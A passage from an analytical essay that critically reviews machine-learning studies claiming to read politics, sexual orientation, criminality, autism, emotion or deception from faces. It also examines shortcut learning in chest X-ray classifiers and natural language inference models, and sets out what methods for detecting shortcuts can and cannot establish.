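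Neither side measured the tilt. Andrews and colleagues inferred it from the blended portraits and a heat map of the areas the network used. Kosinski and colleagues read the same map differently, listing the eyebrows, the eyes, the bridge of the nose, the groove above the upper lip and the corners of the mouth, but not the nostrils or the jaw. They also compared the average faces by eye and saw no obvious difference in head orientation.

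Andrews and colleagues add that 19-year-olds are unlikely to hold their chins at exactly 90 degrees. That is no doubt true, but such errors alone would only add noise. The objection works only if liberals and conservatives tend to err in different directions.

A rough calculation shows how different they would have to be. The study measured lower-face size as the height of the lower face divided by the distance between the pupils. It averaged 1.02, with a standard deviation of 0.09, and correlated with liberalism at −.14. Someone one standard deviation more liberal therefore had a lower face about 1.2% smaller. Suppose that the bottom of the chin sits further back than the top of the lower face, by a fifth of the lower face's height. Tipping the head forward by an angle θ then multiplies the height in the photograph by

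cos θ − 0.2 sin θ

and an angle of about 3° produces the 1.2%. If tilt were the whole explanation, each standard deviation of liberalism would have to go with another 3° of tilt. If the students' head angles had a standard deviation of 5°, tilt and politics would need a correlation of about .6. In everyday photographs, where nobody controls the pose, Kosinski had found a correlation of only .10 between politics and head orientation.

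Tilt may well contribute to the result, but it is unlikely to account for most of it. To produce the network's correlation of .22 alone, tilt would have to correlate with politics about that strongly itself. The laboratory study is therefore reasonable, though not conclusive, evidence that stable features of the face carry a little information about politics. Three-dimensional scans, which Kosinski and colleagues recommend, could resolve the question, because software can turn every scanned head to the same angle before a model processes it. An easier first step would be to estimate the tilt in the existing photographs and check whether it correlates with politics.

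### Hormones and wide faces

Even if two groups differ in the bones of their faces, that doesn't show what caused the difference. The shape of a face depends partly on diet, health and injuries, as Kosinski and colleagues point out, and these vary with how people live. For sexual orientation, Wang and Kosinski proposed a specific cause, exposure to hormones before birth. Andrews and colleagues quote an early version of Wang and Kosinski's paper as saying that the results "provide strong support" for this theory. In the published version, Wang and Kosinski say only that the results are consistent with it. In their reply to critics, they say that this consistency does not prove the theory but supports the validity of their findings.

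Wang and Kosinski trained another network to tell men from women and used its output to score how feminine each face looked. Gay men scored as more feminine than straight men, and lesbians as more masculine than straight women. Andrews and colleagues call this reasoning circular, which seems too strong, since the sexual-orientation classifier could have relied on differences that have nothing to do with gender. But a network that learns to tell men from women in ordinary photographs can use make-up and beards as well as jaw shape, so a high femininity score is weak evidence about bone structure and even weaker evidence about hormones.

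Andrews and colleagues also cite a study of gay men's brothers, in which 52% of identical twins were gay too, compared with 22% of fraternal twins and 11% of genetically unrelated brothers. They conclude that hormones in the womb can't be the only cause of sexual orientation. The figures suggest that genes play a role, but hormones could still be one of several causes.

A more general version of the hormonal argument concerns facial width. Kosinski and Wang say that testosterone affects both facial width and behaviour, such as dominance. Many psychologists have measured facial width with the facial width-to-height ratio, which is the distance between the cheekbones divided by the height of the face, usually measured from the upper lip to the brow. They supposed that men have a higher ratio than women and that it evolved as a signal of strength and aggression.

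Jones, Kordsmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Updating evidence on facial metrics*, tested whether men's ratios are higher than women's. As Petrova (2026) reports in *A popular facial metric for predicting male aggression fails a major test*, they calculated the ratio in five ways from 1,949 laboratory photographs of men and women and adjusted for height and weight. Women had slightly higher ratios than men, but the difference was smaller than the distortion that a change of camera lens can cause. Heavier people had higher ratios and taller people had lower ones, so earlier studies that linked a wide face to aggression may have detected the effects of body weight.

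*No evidence for sexual dimorphism of facial width-to-height ratio* (2012) had already found no significant sex difference in the ratio in three of four samples, and a lower ratio for men in the fourth. The ratio also did not predict political orientation in Kosinski and colleagues' laboratory study.

Jones and colleagues did find that men have much wider faces in absolute terms, even compared with women of the same height and weight, so hormones may still affect face width. But a classifier can't easily measure absolute width from a cropped profile picture, because the picture has no scale and a small face close to the camera looks as wide as a large one further away. A difference between men and women also doesn't show that wider-faced men behave differently from other men.

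The biological claim is thus the least supported of the three, for politics as well as for sexual orientation. Researchers can't randomly assign hormone exposure before birth, but they could follow children whose exposure was recorded, then scan their faces and ask about their orientation once they are adults. Identical twins would help test the role of genes. If the same genes shape both faces and orientation, and nothing else connects the two, a model using standardised scans should do no better than chance at identifying the gay twin in pairs where only one is gay. The same test would work for identical twins who vote for different parties.

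## Do the labels record what the task names?

Participants in the debate about faces and sexual orientation mostly take the labels for granted. That is reasonable for a dating site, where users describe themselves, but in many datasets someone else supplied the labels and may have been answering a different question from the one the task names. Criminality, autism, emotion and deception are useful to compare because their labels come from different sources. The police supplied the labels for criminality, and a retired engineer supplied those for autism by searching the web. Onlookers usually supply the labels for emotion, and experimenters create those for deception by telling people to lie.

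### Convicted men and wanted men

Wu and Zhang (2016), in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, admit that treating court convictions as the right answers was "a serious oversight". They were defending a study in which they trained models to distinguish 730 Chinese men they labelled criminals from 1,126 they labelled non-criminals. All the men were between 18 and 55, with no facial hair or scars, and the pictures were identity photographs rather than mugshots. The best model, a neural network, classified 89.51% of the men correctly, compared with the 61% that would result from labelling every man a non-criminal.

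The labels don't record convictions consistently, only where each photograph came from. Police had published 330 of the 730 criminals' pictures because the men were wanted as suspects, so 45% of the group may never have stood trial. A city police department provided the rest. Wu and Zhang also list 235 violent and 536 non-violent offenders, which adds up to 771 rather than 730. They collected the non-criminals' pictures from the internet and don't mention checking whether any of these men had a criminal record.

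A full list of convictions would be better, but it would still depend on whom the police catch. Suppose that two districts have 1,000 men each, and that 100 men in each have committed a burglary. The police patrol the first district heavily and convict 40 of its burglars, but they convict only 10 in the second. A model that can only tell which district a man comes from picks the man from the first district, or picks at random if both men come from the same one. Given a convicted man and an unconvicted one, it would pick the convicted man 65% of the time, but given a burglar and a man who has never committed a burglary, it would pick the burglar 50% of the time, no better than chance.

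The two sets of photographs also differ in ways unrelated to crime. Wu and Zhang explain that the government issued the criminals' pictures, while most of the others came from organisations such as estate agents and law firms, which had taken them for their websites. Andrews and colleagues looked at the three examples of each group in the original paper. The criminals all seemed to wear black T-shirts and looked older and gloomier, while the non-criminals wore suit jackets and white collars and smiled.

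Wu and Zhang reply that they cropped the pictures to the face before training, which should remove most of the clothing. Their reply about smiling is weaker. They controlled for obvious expressions but not faint ones. They report that their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smile in the typical non-criminal faces, only a somewhat more relaxed look, but a relaxed look is also an expression. One of the features that best separated the groups was the angle between the lines from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth, and even a slight smile widens that angle by pulling the corners apart. On a scale from 0 to 1, the angle averaged 0.30 for criminals and 0.39 for non-criminals.

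To check that the result wasn't due to chance, Wu and Zhang retrained the models on randomly assigned labels, and accuracy fell to 48%. This suggests that the models had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs, but that difference could have been between photographs taken by a government office and those taken by a law firm's photographer. Wu and Zhang also added visible noise to the pictures to mask traces of particular cameras, which reduced the network's accuracy to 77%. The network could still have been using bone structure, but it could just as easily have been using whether the mouth was relaxed.

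### The base-rate reply

Wu and Zhang also accuse journalists of a mistake about probability. Some coverage implied that a man whom the model flags has a nine in ten chance of being a criminal. But 89% is the share of criminals whom the model flags. The share of flagged men who are criminals also depends on how common criminals are, which statisticians call the base rate. If C stands for criminals, N for everyone else and + for a flag, then

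P(C | +) = P(+ | C) P(C) / [P(+ | C) P(C) + P(+ | N) P(N)]

The model flagged 89% of criminals and 7% of non-criminals. Wu and Zhang put the crime rate in China at 0.36%, so a flagged man has only a 4.39% chance of breaking the law.

The effect is still large for a more common trait. Suppose that 1% of people have the trait, and that a test correctly flags 90% of them and correctly clears 90% of everyone else. For 10,000 people, the results are:

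| | Have the trait | Don't have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Cleared | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 flagged people have the trait, or about 8%.

The arithmetic is right, and it is a good reason not to use such a model on the public, which Wu and Zhang say they strongly oppose. Their reply is compatible with the original paper's bold claims of success, although Andrews and colleagues see a "stark contrast" between the two. A test can be informative and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. A police force might even be tempted to use the model, since 4.39% is about 12 times the average rate.

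The reply again takes the labels at face value. The 89% and the 7% measure how often the model agrees with the labels, so 4.39% is at best the chance that a flagged man belongs with the men in the police photographs, not the chance that he will break the law.

In the reply, Wu and Zhang also describe their aim differently, writing that their only motive was to learn whether machines can acquire humanlike social perceptions of faces, and that criminality seemed an easy test case. That would be a reasonable project, but its labels would need to be strangers' ratings of how criminal each man looks. In the original paper, they advertised their method as free of such judgements. As with the GermEval ranking of applicants, the target has a new name but the labels are the same.

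Probably their most important concession is that they had no information about the men's income or social class. They expect their model would do worse if they could control for these.

### Photographs from autism websites

In 2019 Gerald Piosenka, a retired engineer, posted more than 2,900 photographs of children on Kaggle, a site where people share datasets. He labelled half of them autistic and half not. The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks* quotes Piosenka describing his sources as "websites devoted to the subject of autism". But Tim Kersjes, who is in charge of research integrity at the publisher Springer Nature, says in Medical Brief's *Why dozens of autism publications were retracted* (2026) that, as far as he could establish, the photographs of non-autistic children came from all over the internet. Nobody had confirmed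 a diagnosis for any child. A child pictured on an autism website could be autistic, a sibling of an autistic child, or a model in a stock photograph.

Hosseini, Beary and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning for Autism Diagnosis and Facial Analysis in Children*, reported 94.64% accuracy on a version with 3,014 pictures. They described the children as "presumed" to be autistic or healthy and stated that they had not checked. They also left in duplicates, some of which appeared in both the training and the test pictures. They acknowledged that this leakage, where something in the data reveals the test answers, had probably raised their score. They still proposed that doctors could diagnose autism effectively from a picture alone. The journal's editors withdrew the article, writing in their *Retraction* (2023) that the study's design could not justify its conclusions.

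Duplicates are unlikely to explain the whole score. The network made 15 mistakes on 280 test pictures. Even if a fifth of those pictures were duplicates that it had memorised, it would have got 93% of the others right. The psychologist Dorothy Bishop told The Transmitter that the children's varied poses, lighting and expressions would make any real facial difference harder to find. That makes such high scores more suspicious, and the obvious explanation is that the two halves of the dataset came from different kinds of website.

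In *Robust Autism Spectrum Disorder Screening Based on Facial Images (For Disability Diagnosis)*, Alam, Rashid and colleagues (2025) trained models on data that included the Kaggle photographs and found that the autistic and non-autistic pictures differed in average brightness. They took this as a sign of slightly different facial characteristics, but brightness also depends on the room and the camera. Leuner had already predicted sexual orientation better than chance from photographs reduced to 25 coloured squares.

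In 2020, Kabir and colleagues trained a model to sort faces into normal, drug addicted, autistic and criminal. They reported 89.5% accuracy but said only that the images came from the web. Andrews and colleagues suspect that Kabir's team typed the categories into a search engine. A search for autistic people mostly returns pictures of people with Down syndrome or other chromosomal disorders, and a search for convicted criminals mostly returns mugshots. All the "autistic" faces shown in the paper appeared to be of people with chromosomal disorders. That judgment is also a diagnosis from photographs, but it has a better basis because Down syndrome visibly changes the face and autism has no comparable look. A model trained on these pictures would learn to recognise chromosomal disorders, which most autistic people don't have.

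### The retractions

The Transmitter found at least 90 publications that cite a version of Piosenka's dataset. In November 2025, Springer Nature began retracting the ones it had published, with 38 retractions planned. It also decided to remove the text of all but one of these publications, because there was no sign that the families had agreed to the use of the pictures. By March 2026, according to Medical Brief, Springer Nature had nearly finished. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers had attached expressions of concern to 25 articles, and Elsevier, PLOS and Wiley had retracted others. Dozens of papers from other publishers still carried no warning.

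Smut Clyde (2026), in *Burt! This bloke won't Kaggle!*, a scathing blog post about this kind of research, quotes an expression of concern that the Elsevier journal *Heliyon* published in April. In August, Wiley and the Institution of Engineering and Technology retracted another article that relied on children's pictures from the internet. Their *RETRACTION* (2026) cites unverified diagnoses and a lack of consent, the same two reasons that the editors of *PLOS One* gave in a *Retraction* (2025) the previous December. The researchers disagreed with the August retraction, as did most of those in the *PLOS One* case.

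A Springer Nature spokesperson said the publisher's quality filters check for problems such as plagiarism and cannot detect a bad dataset like this one. Kersjes said that job falls to editors and reviewers. Readers of a published paper may not look at its data. *Artificial Intelligence in Autism Spectrum Disorder Diagnosis*, a review of the field, cites 14 studies that used Kaggle photographs. It describes the children as "diagnosed with autism spectrum disorder", whereas Hosseini and colleagues had written "presumed".

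The data has also been hard to withdraw. Kaggle removed the original dataset for breaking its terms of service, but Piosenka uploaded the files to Google Drive, and other users posted copies on Kaggle. Those copies disappeared only after The Transmitter contacted Google.

### What a clinical diagnosis adds

Bishop and Gail Alvares, a researcher at the Kids Research Institute Australia, both say that doctors can't diagnose autism from facial features. But Alvares thinks it is legitimate to study how autism and facial features are related. The face and the brain develop at around the same time in the womb, so a difference in one might reflect a difference in the other. To test this, Alvares says, researchers would need a large, tightly controlled set of photographs, obtained with consent, of children with and without a clinically confirmed diagnosis.

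Andrews and colleagues write that there are no known outward physical differences in autistic people. Lu and Perkowski (2021), in *Deep Learning Approach for Screening Autism Spectrum Disorder in Children*, cite several clinical studies that report some, such as wider-set eyes or a less symmetrical face. Even if these differences exist, a small average difference between two groups would be useless for diagnosing a particular child.

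Lu and Perkowski rejected the Kaggle photographs as a basis for diagnosis and collected their own. They obtained pictures of children diagnosed with autism, with the families' consent, from a rehabilitation centre in China, and added 561 pictures of other children from kindergartens and elementary schools. Their network reached 95% accuracy. These labels are much better, but every autistic child came from the centre and every other child from a school, so a network could do well by recognising the setting or the photographer. Alvares's conditions would rule this out if researchers recruited both groups in the same way and photographed them in the same room.

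Lu and Perkowski also trained a model on the Kaggle photographs and tested it on their own photographs. The model classified 98 of the 113 non-autistic children as autistic. They attribute these errors to race, since only 32 of the 2,936 Kaggle photographs showed children who looked East Asian. That is plausible, but a change of camera or setting could also have caused the errors, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

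Alam and colleagues had more success with a similar test. They trained a model on the Kaggle photographs and frames from online videos, then tested it on 130 new pictures of children in Bangladesh whom they had assessed before enrolment. The model was 90.6% accurate. This result is harder to dismiss because the test pictures came from a new source and the labels were sound. However, the pictures show only 51 children, and the autistic children came from an autism charity while the others came from a college. The model may also have picked up how children look at a camera or hold their faces. That could be a real sign of autism, since clinicians diagnose it from behaviour, but it would not be evidence about face shape.

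Even a valid 95% accuracy would be of limited use in screening. Alam and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1% of children are autistic. At that rate, if a test correctly classifies 95% of autistic children and 95% of other children, only about 16% of the children it flags will be autistic.

Clinical diagnoses can also be missing or wrong. Lu and Perkowski note that in the United States, children from racial minorities who meet the criteria for autism are less likely than white children to be diagnosed and more likely to be misdiagnosed. A model trained on American diagnoses would partly learn which children get to see a specialist, much as a model trained on convictions partly learns whom the police catch.

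### Scowls and anger

Many datasets of facial expressions get their labels from people who look at a picture and choose a word such as "angry". Such a label records what the onlooker thinks, and the person in the picture may have felt something else. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the research on this in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* and concluded that people scowl when angry more often than chance, but typically about 30% of the time, and that they also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration.

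Suppose someone is angry in 100 of 1,000 moments and scowls in 30 of those 100. In the other 900 moments, they scowl 5% of the time, which adds 45 scowls. Only 30 of the 75 scowls, or 40%, come with anger. If onlookers label the scowling moments "angry" and no others, a model that detects scowls perfectly will score 100% on their labels. It will also miss 70 of the 100 angry moments and wrongly label 45 other moments angry.

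Defenders of basic emotion theory, which holds that a few emotions each have a typical expression, have long replied that people learn to hide or exaggerate what they feel. If so, anger without a scowl doesn't refute the link between the two. But a model that relies on scowls to detect anger would still miss everyone who hides their anger, and those may be the people an employer or a police officer most wants to find.

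In *Mapping the Passions*, Cowen, Sauter and colleagues (2019) argue that six stock expressions are too crude a test of what faces convey, and that people can distinguish dozens of emotions when they can also use the body, the voice and the situation. They may well be right that richer data would reveal more. But if onlookers choose the labels, a dataset with forty emotion words still records their judgments rather than what the person felt, as a dataset with six does. Asking people what they felt at the time would be an improvement, although they can be mistaken or reluctant to say.

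### Lies on request

Deception seems easier to label, because an experimenter can know which statements are false. Tsuchiya and colleagues, whose study Andrews and colleagues describe, wanted a tool that would alert interviewers when someone on a video call might be lying. They asked four participants to describe images, some of them falsely, and recorded their faces, head and eye movements, and pulse. A model trained on the recordings detected the false descriptions with high accuracy.

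Four people are far too few to show that the method works on others. Even if the model had worked perfectly on all four, a method that works on only 47% of people would produce that result about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). If Tsuchiya and colleagues trained and tested on recordings of the same four people, the model could also have learned each person's habits.

The labels accurately record whether a participant was following an instruction to give a false description. A participant who calls a dog a cat because a researcher asked them to has deceived nobody, whereas a job applicant who lies about a degree chooses to lie, wants the interviewer to believe it and has something to lose. Inventing a description probably takes more effort than giving a true one, so the model may have detected effort. In that case it would flag an honest applicant who is struggling to remember a date and clear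 a liar who has rehearsed.

Researchers could fairly easily check whether a lie-detection model detects deception or mental effort. They could ask people to give true answers that are hard to recall and false answers that they have memorised. If the model flagged the difficult truths and missed the memorised lies, it would be detecting effort.

### What better records could mend

Labels can fail to record even a clearly defined trait, such as blood type. According to Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (2026), more than a dozen papers since 2023 report predicting blood type from fingerprints with high accuracy. Researchers in Australia say that the fingerprint images, which came from several Kaggle collections, all appear to derive from a single older dataset that contains no blood types. If they are right, someone added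 the labels without testing anyone's blood.

Wu and Zhang's check with random labels shows why the high accuracy is strange. Models can't do well on new people if the labels are arbitrary, so the scores need another explanation, perhaps leakage or differences in image processing between blood groups. Blood type itself is a sound concept, though, and a laboratory could look for a connection by testing the blood of a few thousand volunteers and taking their fingerprints.

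Autism is fairly close to this. Researchers can replace a guess from a website with a clinical assessment and recruit both groups of children through the same clinics. Autism varies a great deal from person to person, and the result would concern only diagnoses, but the question would have an answer. Studies of deception mainly need more participants and lies that matter to the people telling them. For example, an employer could check the qualifications applicants claim against university records, though some cases would remain unclear, such as exaggerations that the applicant half believes.

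Better records would help less with emotion. Researchers can ask people how they feel instead of asking onlookers, but psychologists disagree about whether anger is a single state with typical signs or a name for many different states. If anger is many different states, two people who both truthfully report it may have little in common for a model to find.

Anonymous surveys could improve the criminality labels by counting offences that never reach a court, and a model might predict some of those offences. But Wu and Zhang presented their study as a test of whether faces reveal "innate traits", and even a complete list of everyone's offences would not record an innate trait. Labels based on that list would put a forger and a murderer in the same group, and leave out anyone with the same character who never had the opportunity to offend. They would also depend on the law. A man in a relationship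 with another man is a criminal in some countries, and his label would change if he moved to a country where such relationships are legal.

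## When the target is real, what have models learned?

Whether a patient has pneumonia doesn't depend on the law, and doctors can check by combining an X-ray with symptoms and laboratory tests. Models have still learned shortcuts for detecting pneumonia and COVID-19, and for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers have found it much easier to catch these shortcuts because the tasks have right answers.

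### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Labels taken from radiologists' written reports marked 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Zech and colleagues trained a neural network on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH together, and kept the Indiana X-rays for an external test, which uses data from a source not used in training.

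On new patients from Mount Sinai and the NIH, the network had an AUC of 0.931, meaning that given one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, it ranked them correctly about 93% of the time. On patients from Indiana, the AUC was 0.815, with a wide margin of error because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia.

Much of the 0.931 comes from telling the hospitals apart. Consider a rule that ignores the X-rays and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. Mount Sinai supplied 91.5% of the X-rays with pneumonia and 20.1% of those without, so the rule gets

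AUC = 1/2 + (0.915 − 0.201)/2 ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues found that ranking the patients in their test set only by hospital gave an AUC of 0.861. Their network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone, but 0.931 on both groups together. The pooled score was higher because about three quarters of the pairs that make up the AUC contain one patient from each hospital, and the network must have ranked roughly 98% of those pairs correctly.

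A network trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. Technicians put a metal token in the corner of an X-ray to mark left or right, and the tokens differ between hospitals, but the network could also identify the hospital from most other parts of the image. Using a single hospital would not remove the problem. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department had scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their X-rays apart every time. Pneumonia rates also differed, at 41.1% in the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

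To test whether these differences cause the shortcut, Zech and colleagues drew five samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Exactly 5% of the patients in every sample had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
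| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network with the best score at its own hospitals had the worst score in Indiana. The original drop from 0.931 to 0.815 could have occurred because Indiana's patients were harder to diagnose. This comparison is stronger evidence because the networks were all tested on the same Indiana patients, and the one trained on balanced data did about as well on them as on patients from its own hospitals.

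### COVID-19 and the letters on an X-ray

During the first year of the pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt the kind of dataset these teams had used. Its 408 positive X-rays came from an online collection of images taken from websites and scientific papers. Its 112,120 negative X-rays were the same NIH images that Zech and colleagues had used. In an article by the Allen School (2021), the researchers' computer science school, Janizek calls this "worst-case confounding", since the source of an X-ray is enough to determine its label.

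DeGrave and colleagues also built a second dataset, with positive and negative X-rays from the same region of Spain, which they expected to contain fewer shortcuts. Networks trained on either dataset had an AUC above 0.99 on new images from the same dataset, but AUCs of 0.76 and 0.70 on images from the other. The margin above chance (0.5) therefore fell by roughly half, although the Allen School article says that accuracy itself fell by half.

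A drop like this can have a cause other than shortcut learning. X-rays in scientific papers tend to show obvious disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected person can have clear lungs. DeGrave and colleagues checked this by counting a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the drop remained.

DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the cues. Saliency maps, which are heat maps like those Kosinski and Wang used, sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark left and right, the corners of the image and the diaphragm. The researchers tested the letters by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. Before the swap, the network gave the negative patient odds of about one in a million of having COVID-19. With the positive patient's letters, the odds were almost even. Hardly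 any of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect. The experiment proves that the letters changed the result for this patient, but one pair of images can't show how often they determine the result.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease. Half of the performance disappeared when they tested the networks on new data. They point out that networks can also recognise a patient's sex, or whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, at hospitals they have never seen. These cues could account for some of the remaining half, but they didn't show that their COVID-19 networks used them, so their conclusion is plausible but unproven. Few patients are likely to have been harmed. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use was probably "rare or nonexistent" because doctors mostly relied on laboratory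 tests.

### X-rays without lungs

Another way to look for shortcuts is to hide the part of the image that a doctor would need. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues did this in *Mask of Truth* (2025), using 93,203 Spanish chest X-rays and five conditions, including pneumonia and an enlarged heart. They trained networks on whole images, images with the lungs blacked out, and images of the lungs alone. In one version, they blacked out a rectangle covering the lungs to hide their outline too. Networks trained on these images still had an AUC of at least 0.74 for every condition. For pneumonia, a simple model given only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam had an AUC of 0.60, so the networks were using more than those three facts.

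The networks trained on whole images did better when Sourget and colleagues hid the lungs than when they showed only the lungs. This comparison isn't entirely fair, since some signs of disease, such as fluid around the lungs, lie just outside them. But as Sourget and colleagues enlarged the black area, the score for pneumonia stayed above chance until no image was left. A radiology resident who looked at images with the relevant region hidden found only 2 of 35 cases, and one of those was an enlarged heart that was still visible. On X-rays from the NIH, the networks trained on images without lungs did little better than guessing, so most of what they had learned worked only on the Spanish images.

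Sourget and colleagues ran the same test on 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye, where the task was to detect glaucoma. Doctors look at the optic disc, the spot where the nerve leaves the eye, and judge how much of it a hollow called the cup takes up. The networks' scores were much as one would hope:

| Part of the photograph shown | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 0.68 |
| Only the disc | 0.78 |
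| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except a rectangle around the disc | 0.44 |

These scores gave no sign of a shortcut, but Sourget and colleagues also checked whether the networks were using the size of the disc, which doesn't indicate glaucoma on its own. They slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc, but only in the photographs of eyes with glaucoma. The network trained on discs alone then separated the two groups perfectly. It had apparently learned to treat a large disc as a sign of disease, a mistake that doctors make too. The test reveals less about the network trained on whole photographs, because those photographs had no cut-out around the disc. But saliency maps also highlighted the edges of the photographs, where the three cameras in the dataset leave different marks.

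### Answering with half the question

Language researchers have long used natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. For two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, paid workers wrote one hypothesis of each kind for each premise. A model should not be able to work out the answer from the hypothesis alone.

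Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. This is a partial-input baseline, a model given only part of the input, which should not be enough to do the task. It got 67% right on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI, compared with about 35% for always giving the most common answer.

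The cues came from the workers' habits. One worker contradicted a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks by writing that she was not taking money for them, and negative words such as "nobody" and "never" are strong signs of a contradiction throughout the data. "Cat" is another strong sign, probably because many of the SNLI premises describe pictures of dogs. Hypotheses that follow from their premises often replace a specific word with a general one, such as "animal" or "outdoors", both of which appeared in the example in the workers' instructions. These habits don't make any label wrong, as Gururangan and colleagues point out, so better labels would not remove the cues.

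Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested a model that saw only the hypotheses on ten datasets. On six, it did better than always guessing the most common answer. On one dataset it scored 86.6%, while the best published model, which also had the premises, scored 80.6%. Poliak and colleagues add that some of this success could be legitimate, because general knowledge can make a hypothesis more or less likely before anyone reads the premise.

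A model may not use a cue that is present in its dataset. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into pairs that their classifier got right without the premise and pairs that it got wrong. The best of three models that also used the premise scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. This gap suggests that the model used the cues, although pairs without cues may also be harder in other ways.

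*Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports that BERT and two similar models, trained on complete pairs, fell to about 35% on MultiNLI questions when the premise was removed, no better than always giving the most common answer. This drop doesn't show that the models relied on the premise, because a model that responds to a missing premise by always giving the same answer would also score about 35%, whatever cues it uses when the pair is complete. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) found similar behaviour in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* When they removed all nouns from such questions, one recent model gave the same answer at least 96% of the time on three sets of them.

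### The doctor and the actor

A partial-input baseline can't find a shortcut that requires both sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were using one of these, which is to assume that a premise implies any hypothesis made up of its words. The rule works well on MultiNLI, where 2,158 training pairs support it and only 261 contradict it. It fails on this pair:

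- **Premise:** The doctor was paid by the actor.
- **Hypothesis:** The doctor paid the actor.

Every word of the hypothesis is in the premise, but the actor is the one who paid. McCoy and colleagues generated a test set of 30,000 pairs, called HANS, to test this rule and two narrower versions of it. The hypothesis follows from the premise in half of the pairs.

On HANS, four models that did well on MultiNLI nearly always answered that the hypothesis follows from the premise. They were almost perfect on the half of the examples where it does follow, and mostly below 10% on the other half, where guessing would give 50%. BERT, the strongest of them, got none right when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object. Online workers also found HANS hard, with 76% correct, but they made about as many mistakes on one half as on the other. Three linguists averaged 97%. Difficult sentences alone therefore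 don't explain the models' errors.

Models of this kind still fail the test. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT, after ordinary training on MultiNLI, scores 84.6% on that dataset but 9.5% on pairs like the doctor and the actor. The baseline models in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) labeled the hypothesis as following from the premise in 94.7% of HANS pairs. But these are small models trained for a single task, and few people would now use one to understand text.

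### What current language models do

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight large language models in November 2026. They removed words that a person would need and measured how much of each model's performance above chance survived:

R = 100 × (score on altered pairs − chance) / (score on intact pairs − chance)

When nouns were removed, the seven models that answered directly kept 36% to 70% of their performance on MultiNLI. OLMo 3 32B, for example, scored 89.3% on the intact pairs and had an R of 70, so it still got about 72% right without nouns. On ANLI, a dataset whose writers had tried to fool strong models, the same seven kept only 14% to 29%. The eighth model, Grok 4.7, reasons before it answers and kept similar shares on both datasets (43% on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI).

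The models might have memorised MultiNLI, which has been online for years. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 368 new pairs, mostly from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Some imitated the style of MultiNLI, and others avoided its best-known cues. When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MultiNLI-style pairs than on the others. When everything except nouns and verbs was removed, including words like "not" and "never", the seven models tested did better on the pairs that avoided the cues. Memorisation can't explain this pattern, since no model had been trained on the pairs.

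The models also correctly classified 93% to 98% of the intact pairs without cues, so they can evidently draw these inferences when no easy cue is available. This is a much better result than BERT's on HANS. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that their results reflect the benchmark more than the models, because a model can do well on MultiNLI either by inference or by spotting cues. That seems right, though in most cases only one volunteer checked each new pair. The pairs also were not designed to test word overlap, so the good scores don't show how these models would do on HANS.

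### What each method can establish

All these methods can expose a shortcut, but none of them can show that a model has no shortcuts.

| Method | What a positive result proves | What a negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| External test: the score falls on data from elsewhere | Something that matters to the score differs between the places, which could be a cue, the patients or the labels | Shortcuts that work in both places |
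| Hidden region: the score survives without the relevant part | The rest of the image predicts the label | Shortcuts inside the relevant part, such as the size of the optic disc |
| Partial input: a model does well on part of the question | The dataset gives away answers, though a given model may not use them | Shortcuts that need the whole question, such as word overlap |
| Targeted counterexample: the model fails where a suspected shortcut fails | The model doesn't reliably follow the intended rule | Shortcuts that nobody thought to test |
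| Saliency map: an irrelevant area lights up | If the map is accurate, that area affected this answer | What the model used within a relevant area, and faint cues spread across the image |

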